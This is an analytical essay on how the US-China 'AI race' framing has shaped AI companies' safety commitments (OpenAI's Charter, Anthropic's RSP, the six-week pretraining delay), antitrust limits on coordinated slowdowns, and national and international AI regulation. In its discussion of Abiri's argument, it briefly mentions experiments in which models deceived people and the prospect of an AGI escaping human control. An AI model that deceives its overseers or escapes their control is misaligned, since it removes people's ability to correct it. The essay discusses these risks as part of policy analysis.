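Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That month, the news site The Intercept reported that OpenAI had removed "military and warfare" from the list. Users still could not "develop or use weapons" with its models, but an army could now use them for paperwork or cyber defence. OpenAI explained that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This explanation concerned work with a customer and did not depend on a race with China.

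OpenAI's other change concerns the race directly. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The idea was that if the runner-up dropped out and helped, the leader would no longer have to hurry. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited this clause, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as evidence that the company's structure gave it good incentives.

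In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles without the Charter's promise, Euronews (2026) reported. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Like the Charter, he argued against letting one winner dominate, but OpenAI no longer has to do anything if a safer competitor gets ahead.

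OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI was always hard to enforce, because OpenAI would have decided for itself which projects qualified. It was also easy to make in 2018, when nobody seemed close. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI models had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described Anthropic as "beating OpenAI at its own game". Anthropic could plausibly have argued that it was the kind of project OpenAI had promised to help.

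That may not be why OpenAI dropped the promise, since Altman gave a different reason. But if competition played a part, it was probably with other American companies, because OpenAI was never likely to stop work to assist a Chinese project.

### Did companies weaken their safety frameworks because of rivals?

A safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its models for dangerous abilities and deciding how to respond if it finds them. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company might have to add safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks, in different ways, to take account of less careful competitors.

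In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its standards in response to a competitor. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which is understandable because one careless company could give others a reason to relax. The conditions would limit this if OpenAI followed them strictly. Outsiders could check for the public announcement, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met the other conditions.

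Anthropic dropped its conditional commitment to pause AI development when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It published the first version in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version defined levels of capability and the protections each would require, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outstripped its safety procedures.

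Here Anthropic did give competition as a reason for revising its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred a more flexible approach over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as based on more than two years' experience with the policy, and as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, some with external review. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which Anthropic kept in the version it released in July.

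Outsiders may therefore learn more about the risks than they did before, but Anthropic has less of an obligation to stop because of them. In his commentary on the change, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks that blaming competitive pressure is an oversimplification but not wrong. He reports that many people who follow the company closely consider this a broken commitment, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. That distrust also hurts Anthropic's competitors, including any that meant to keep their promises.

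The executive's argument has some force. If the main danger comes from the least careful company, a pause by a more careful one might achieve little and would leave the careless one ahead. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. A promise to pause is mainly useful when a company has a reason not to pause, and the most obvious reason was always that it would lose ground to competitors.

The executive didn't say which competitors, but Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. American regulators can't do much about DeepSeek, so the two seem to have been thinking at least partly of domestic competitors.

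### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Hegseth demanded contracts that permit "any lawful use", but Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted an assurance that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems.

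The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the first designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

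Anthropic's case suggests that a company can believe in the race without giving up its ethical limits. It accepts much of the arms race framing and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. It did not refuse military work in general, but objected to two uses. A company that believes democracies should lead in AI can decide to drop its list of forbidden uses, as Google did, but it can also conclude that a democracy shouldn't use AI for mass surveillance of its own citizens, which would do little to help the country compete with China.

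The appeals court's reasoning could discourage other companies from following Anthropic's example. Any developer that keeps control over how its models behave now has some reason to fear the same designation if it argues with the Pentagon about their use.

### The six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down on its own, nine months after dropping its commitment to do so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several voluntary steps, including postponing the pretraining of the company's next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes a passage that gives the main reasons as better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.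 Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had also paused model launches and would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project forecasters' median estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic hasn't stopped the rest of its research. Lifland thinks the forecasters' model slightly underestimates the effect.

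The 14-day wait may matter more. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, the forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their estimate isn't independent confirmation.

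All of these figures measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, but the delay had more than one purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models much harder to steal, the benefit could be greater than that of postponing dangerous AI by two or three days. However, outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

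The announcement doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, but a rise would be surprising if investors punished every sign of restraint. The article also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company moving that quickly can absorb a short delay more easily than one struggling to keep up.

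Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A better-documented example is from September, when Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that OpenAI said it would match this within a day. Anthropic's evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

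Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence pushes others to pursue it too, while the safety practices they copy are far from adequate. The example of the evaluators shows that companies will copy a commitment that requires fairly little sacrifice, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because no competitor had to give up a lead to match it.

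### China, commercial rivals or defence contracts?

Amodei's own figures suggest that American companies have more to fear from each other than from China, at least in the short term. He estimates that American frontier models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that lead, but almost half of a three-month lead over another American company. If Anthropic worried only about China, it could have waited considerably longer.

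This assumes that the Chinese companies are that far behind. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspects that American companies have become more willing to slow down because they have made it harder for Chinese ones to copy their models through distillation, though no company has confirmed this. If he is right, fear of China had kept American companies from slowing down until recently.

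The appeal of defence contracts is clearest in the changes to Google's and OpenAI's rules on military use, since the old rules were an obstacle to selling to the military. But the contracts have been fairly small so far. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, about a quarter of one percent of what Anthropic raised on the stock market. The companies may have hoped for larger contracts later, or wanted to stay on good terms with a government that can make it harder for them to do business. They could have had either motive without believing in a race with China, although a race is a more attractive explanation to give staff who object to military work.

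Defence contracts explain little about the safety frameworks or the Charter, which mostly restrained companies from building or releasing powerful models too quickly. The evidence there points to commercial rivals, though the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* mention both kinds of competition, writing that "each company—and country" is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also lists domestic competition, global competition, the profit motive and opposition from Trump among the obstacles to a slowdown.

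Competition with China may influence companies more through the government than through their own plans. A law binding every American company would remove most of the commercial pressure, but a president who fears losing to China has a reason not to sign one. Without such a law, the companies still have to worry about each other.

### Why don't the companies agree to slow down together?

Companies that are afraid to slow down alone could, in principle, agree to slow down together. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging".

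Antitrust law makes it difficult for companies to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Because customers usually benefit when companies compete to improve their products, an agreement to improve them more slowly could be illegal even if everyone involved had good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court thought that arguments for exempting an industry from competition should be made to Congress.

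Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers and argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of subscriptions. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint built almost entirely from public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses.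 The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if the companies control its safety through private, self-serving agreements. Whether or not they win, the case gives lawyers at AI companies a reason to advise executives against publicly endorsing rivals' proposals. That is unfortunate for Amodei's race to the top, which depends on companies announcing good practices and others matching them.

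Some critics doubt that the companies need a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse and propose ways to hold safety talks without it. Karpf, who accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A company in the lead has more to gain from a slowdown than one trying to catch up, so a private agreement might protect Anthropic's position as well as the public.

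The critics' worry seems strongest for agreements on pace, such as releasing models less often, because these are much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. If companies instead share information about how a model escaped its safeguards, their customers lose little, and the companies that are behind benefit as much as the leader. A waiver for sharing this information wouldn't necessarily have to cover agreements on pace, although Amodei wants companies to coordinate on both.

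Getting legal protection for standards agreed between competitors is no easier in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that it informally protects such standards only when they concern sustainability.

Anthropic's delay avoided the antitrust problem because the company acted alone. Legislation would avoid it too, since companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. But Congress would probably need the support of the White House, which ABC News reports doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China.

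## How has the framing changed national AI regulation?

American technology companies have been telling lawmakers since at least 2018 that regulation would help China. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument about face recognition in the Senate that April, though he accepted that companies should need special consent for such sensitive features, according to Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points*. According to his notes, which appeared in press photographs, he planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

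Quartz noted that China had three billion-dollar companies specialising in face recognition while the United States had none. It attributed this largely to the Chinese government, which backed the companies and used the technology for surveillance. A looser American consent rule would not have closed that gap.

### The campaign against California's safety bill

In 2024 opponents used the same argument against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophes such as a biological attack, and barred them from releasing a model that still carried an unreasonable risk of causing one. The state senate passed the bill by a large majority in May.

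Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, set up a website against California's SB 1047. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes the firm's claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned that Chinese companies were quickly catching up, and called this "the worst time" for new burdens. But the letter's seven main objections are mostly about the bill itself, including its vague wording, the threat of perjury charges against people who certify a model's risks, and fines of 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The firm mentioned China again in its objection about California's economy, warning that developers might move there or to other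 states or countries.

OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once in its own letter, when arguing that Washington rather than California should regulate the most powerful models because a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Other opponents did not mention China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, objected that the bill was premature, duplicated federal work and would hurt small businesses that rely on open-source AI. Fortune (2024) lists several complaints about the bill, including that it would help China, that it was vague and that developers feared being liable for what their customers did.

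Some people who had worked on military competition supported California's SB 1047. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024) names Jack Shanahan, the general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported it. Anthropic was at least as worried about China as the others, so concern about China didn't determine a company's position.

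Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) doesn't mention China. He objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, so it would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model and might miss a small, dangerous one. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security.

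Newsom may have had unwritten reasons for the veto. Members of California's congressional delegation had encouraged it, and he noted that his state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which he presumably wanted to keep. But in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Competition with China had not eased by then, so the bills' contents probably mattered more to him than the race.

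### From Biden's safety order to "Winning the Race"

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. A week later David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that R1 showed Trump was right to revoke the order, which he said "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

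DeepSeek's R1 model can't have been the reason for the repeal of Biden's executive order on AI, because the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, thought it was obvious that China would not restrict its own companies, but China had had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023.

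Trump then ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan, and companies sent in suggestions in March 2025. Abiri shows how often they tied lighter regulation to national security. OpenAI warned that state laws could "undermine" it, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful model quickly.

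OpenAI's position changed considerably between 2023 and 2025. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to senators that a federal agency license the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI still praised Biden's order as a landmark. By March 2025 it wanted cooperation with the government to be voluntary. R1 had made the competition look closer, which could explain some of this. But OpenAI had already cited China in 2024 while asking for federal regulation, so competition with China did not by itself require a voluntary system. The arrival of a president who disliked regulation seems at least as important.

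The White House published its AI plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. It opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It tells agencies to cut red tape, discourages state regulation, and speeds up data-centre construction and government purchases of AI. As Arbel and Tokson note, it also calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. Removing references to diversity has no obvious connection to competition with China, so the race seems to have provided a title for a plan that also served the administration's other political aims.

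The most ambitious attempt to use the arms race argument was a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. Announcing a Senate hearing that month, Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of imposing European-style rules. The head of a technology trade group called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Its critics included Republican governors who wanted to keep their own states' laws. Trump revived the effort in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

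Companies have since put more money behind the argument. According to Transformer, the Meta-funded American Edge Project ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". In August 2025, investors at Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that it says would help China gain "global AI superiority".

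### What would have to be true for deregulation to bring security?

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* examines the reasoning behind this campaign. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that each extra month of speed adds more to national security than oversight could add by reducing risk. A government that believes this will put off regulation until it has won. Abiri does not ask whether there really is a race. He asks whether deregulation would make a country safer if there were one, and argues that this requires three assumptions to hold together:

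- Moving faster for a while produces a lead that rivals can't quickly close.
- Regulation slows developers down enough to matter.
- Reaching the frontier first makes a country safer, even after counting the new dangers from systems that it has barely regulated.

His case against a lasting lead is similar to Arbel and Tokson's, with more figures. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year, though this exaggerates the change because the best models were nearing full marks, which left little room for a gap. Both leads shrank even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and only $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Even Amodei, who wants to preserve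 the American lead, thinks it is short.

### Does regulation slow companies down?

Abiri's evidence is weakest on the second assumption. He writes that a meta-analysis of 58 international studies confirms that environmental regulations consistently drive innovation, citing Cohen and Tubb's *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018). But that paper covered 103 publications, not 58, and studied productivity and competitiveness. Across more than 2,000 estimates, the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common for countries and regions than for firms or industries. Cohen and Tubb considered this consistent with the idea that strict but flexible rules make a country more competitive over time.

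The number 58 may come from a different meta-analysis, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024), which covered 58 papers and reached a narrower conclusion, that environmental regulation generally had a positive effect on green innovation. Rules against pollution give companies an obvious reason to invent cleaner technology. AI safety rules might similarly lead to better safety research, but this does not mean that companies would build more capable models sooner. The OECD calls the evidence on innovation and productivity inconclusive so far. This weakens both Abiri's claim that regulation consistently helps and the claim that it consistently does serious harm.

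Abiri also presents a survey about digital assets as early evidence about AI-specific regulation. Coinbase and EY-Parthenon (2025) asked more than 350 institutional investors about cryptocurrencies and similar products, and 57% named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would help the digital asset market grow. The survey, which Abiri cites from AMPLYFI's *How institutional investment trends are reshaping market intelligence in 2025* (2025), provides no evidence about what AI investors want.

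Some of his other examples compare good regulation with bad regulation, whereas the deregulators want to compare regulation with none. The median time for the US Food and Drug Administration to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in recent years. This shows that a regulator can get much faster, but not that regulation makes new drugs available sooner. Similarly, companies that tested products under supervision in the "sandbox" run by Britain's financial regulator got authorised 40% faster than usual, but they still needed authorisation. IBM's report that common standards for documenting data cut the time to clear outside data by 58% is closer to AI, but it describes the company's own data management, not the effect of a law.

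Abiri acknowledges that regulation can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. His conclusion that "how we regulate matters far more than whether we regulate" is too strong for his evidence, but he is probably right that some rules cost little. For example, Biden's requirement that companies report safety tests they already ran was unlikely to delay a model by months.

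### Does speed bring security?

Abiri tests the third assumption over three periods, using a framework Amodei presented to the Senate in 2023. His main near-term worries are disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Abiri wants labels that record where an image came from, more openness about how platforms recommend content, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. A foreign intelligence agency running its own model would not obey an American labelling law, but rules for platforms could still limit how far its fakes spread.

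Over the following few years, he expects AI to help more people make biological weapons. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and test models before release. This is the best part of his case, because a terrorist with an American model endangers Americans whether or not China is ahead. A country that drops these checks to stay ahead accepts a risk to its own population.

He thinks that in the long term, an AGI that escaped human control might leave no chance to correct the mistake. He relies partly on experiments in which current models deceived people, and partly on AI 2027, a fictional scenario of how an AI race might unfold. The scenario can illustrate his argument, but it isn't evidence that events would go that way. As an example of how easily models escape their developers, he carelessly writes that the weights of Llama 3 leaked within days. Meta published Llama 3 itself,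 and the article he cites is from March 2023 and concerns the first Llama.

### The deregulators' best reply

The deregulators could use Abiri's point about short leads against him. If Chinese companies can match an American model within a year and openly release their own, an American safety rule also gives only temporary protection, because a terrorist could then download the Chinese model. The United States would have borne the burden of the rule and might also have fallen behind.

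This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify dropping all safeguards. A few months can be valuable if people use them to fix software or stock vaccines. Some rules also protect people from the models they use, regardless of where else the technology exists. A hospital's patients benefit from a well-tested American system even if an untested Chinese one is available.

The deregulators can also say that Abiri has set them too high a bar. They can oppose a particular rule because they think it would cost a lot and achieve little, without believing that every month of speed is worth more than any possible safeguard. Andreessen Horowitz argues this way in most of its letter. But to make that case, deregulators have to discuss the details of the rule, which "we must beat China" doesn't address.

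Abiri also considers a more ambitious argument, that democracies must reach AGI first so that authoritarian governments can't impose their values on the world. He answers that those governments could steal or copy what democracies build. How easily they could do so depends on security. A government might preserve a lead for a while by forcing AI companies to protect their models while leaving them almost free of other rules, but it would then be regulating because of the race.

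He is less convincing when he argues that early regulation gives a country a lasting advantage. One of his examples is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds rivals as well as the countries that first wanted it. It is a good precedent for an international agreement, but it is little evidence of what happens to a country that regulates alone.

### China relaxed its rules but kept them

China loosened its planned AI rules in 2023, and competition may have been one reason. In April its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. According to Abiri, the draft would have required every company to get a licence in advance and made them responsible for the truth of their models' output. No developer could have guaranteed that, since all chatbots make mistakes. The final version, which took effect on 15 August, dropped both requirements and applied only to products for the public.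 Reuters judged it far less onerous than the draft.

The regulator kept the parts that mattered most to the Communist Party. Companies still had to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and make sure their models upheld "core socialist values". In practice, many also still needed official approval. Eleven companies had reportedly received it by 4 September, and by March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered.

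Abiri writes that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months, but also that most leading Chinese models got through the regulatory process within weeks. The dates largely explain the difference. Baidu presented ERNIE Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect, so it spent most of that time waiting for the rules. This supports Abiri's view that uncertainty can delay a company more than a clear procedure does. Chinese companies had to satisfy a regulator before a public launch at a time when American ones did not.

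The evidence that rivalry caused the changes is circumstantial. Xi Jinping had told officials in 2018 to take the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China regulates AI leniently to help its companies compete. But a government with a weak economy would have wanted a new industry to grow even without a rival, and the rule about truth was unworkable. Abiri acknowledges that outsiders have to infer Beijing's reasons from its public statements and the successive drafts of its rules.

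American policy may also affect the debate within China. Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's Action Plan came out in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's impression, but it is the reverse of White House adviser David Sacks's argument, so supporters of deregulation in each country can point to the other.

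### Europe's turn to competitiveness

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and soon became concerned about its cost. In April 2025 the European Commission published an AI Continent Action Plan, which aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI, and asked companies how it could make the act easier to comply with, especially for small ones. In November it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months.

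Competition, mostly economic, clearly influenced these changes. European officials feared that their companies would fall further behind American ones, not that China would win a war. They also faced direct pressure from Washington, including a warning against "excessive regulation" from Vice President JD Vance at the Paris summit in February 2025.

Anu Bradford, a law professor whom Abiri cites, thinks regulation is a minor cause of Europe's weakness in technology. She puts more blame on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If she is right, relaxing the AI Act will do little to help European companies catch up. Regulation does have some drawbacks, however. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz pointed to Apple's and Meta's decisions not to offer some of their AI models in the EU.

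The Commission kept the original start date for its most important powers over AI developers. The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far, the competitiveness campaign has made European regulation lighter and slower in some areas but has not stopped it.

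### When the race led to more regulation

In the United States, fear of China has also produced new restrictions on companies, most clearly export controls, which limit what American companies may sell and to whom. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the Biden administration's October 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked for the National Security Commission on AI, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. In May 2025, after Trump had tightened the controls, Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. Some companies object to safety rules as a burden on innovation, but probably none of those rules has cost as much.

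Biden's safety order also relied on a national security law. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make companies report their safety tests. In his farewell address, Biden said both that AI needed safeguards and that America, not China, must lead. Chuck Schumer had combined the two ideas in June 2023, when he launched a plan for AI legislation in the Senate. He warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead" and set the rules for AI, and argued that Congress should therefore write its own.

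The Trump administration moved in the same direction in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order says it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

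Less than a year after "Winning the Race", the administration took a leading American company's best models off the market for almost three weeks. It did this with export controls, a tool that Washington had expanded to hold back China. An administration that wanted speed above everything else would have left the models on the market.

The framing therefore seems to affect which kinds of regulation are popular more than how much regulation there is. Politicians who talk about a race readily support controls that keep technology from rivals or give security agencies more power. They are less supportive of rules on bias, privacy or misinformation, which mainly protect people at home. SB 1047 doesn't fit this pattern well, because its opponents said it would help China even though it dealt with biological and cyber weapons. But it would have given power to California, while the actions of June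 2026 gave it to the federal government.

### Does the framing decide policy?

Several of these decisions can be explained without the race. The Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order before R1 existed, and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. OpenAI cited China both when it wanted federal rules and when it wanted a voluntary system. On exports, Biden's officials thought winning meant denying China chips, while Sacks thought it meant selling them. The race argument can't settle a question when it supports both sides. It can also fail badly even with a lot of money behind it, as it did in the Senate's vote on the ban on state laws.

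The chip controls are the best evidence that the framing sometimes decides policy. They hurt a powerful American company and offered few domestic benefits, so it is hard to imagine the government adopting them unless it believed it was competing with China for something very important. But the effect of the framing is hard to separate from the effect of the rivalry itself, since officials with access to intelligence about the Chinese military might have imposed controls even if nobody had ever used the word "race".

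Abiri thinks the framing has a broader effect, making politicians reluctant to propose strict rules unless China accepts them too. This could be true but hard to document, because bills that are never written leave no voting record. The lack of a comprehensive federal AI law is consistent with this view. But Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, partly because of disputes over whether it should override state laws. The same dispute has held up AI legislation, and would have done so even without competition from China.

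## What has the framing done to international agreements on AI?

A national law doesn't bind a rival country's companies, so governments that worry about a race also have a reason to seek shared rules. Since 2023 they have mostly done this at AI summits, at the United Nations, and in direct talks between the United States and China.

### The AI summits

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He invited China, although his predecessor, Liz Truss, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to identify the risks together, to write policies suited to their own circumstances, and to meet again. The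 declaration did not require any government to adopt a particular rule.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments would help test new models before and after release. This agreement was more concrete than the declaration. The summit also led to a more inclusive scientific effort, an international report on AI safety chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About thirty countries, including China, nominated experts to advise on it.

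In Seoul in May 2024, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model meaningfully helping someone make a biological weapon. China took part but did not sign.

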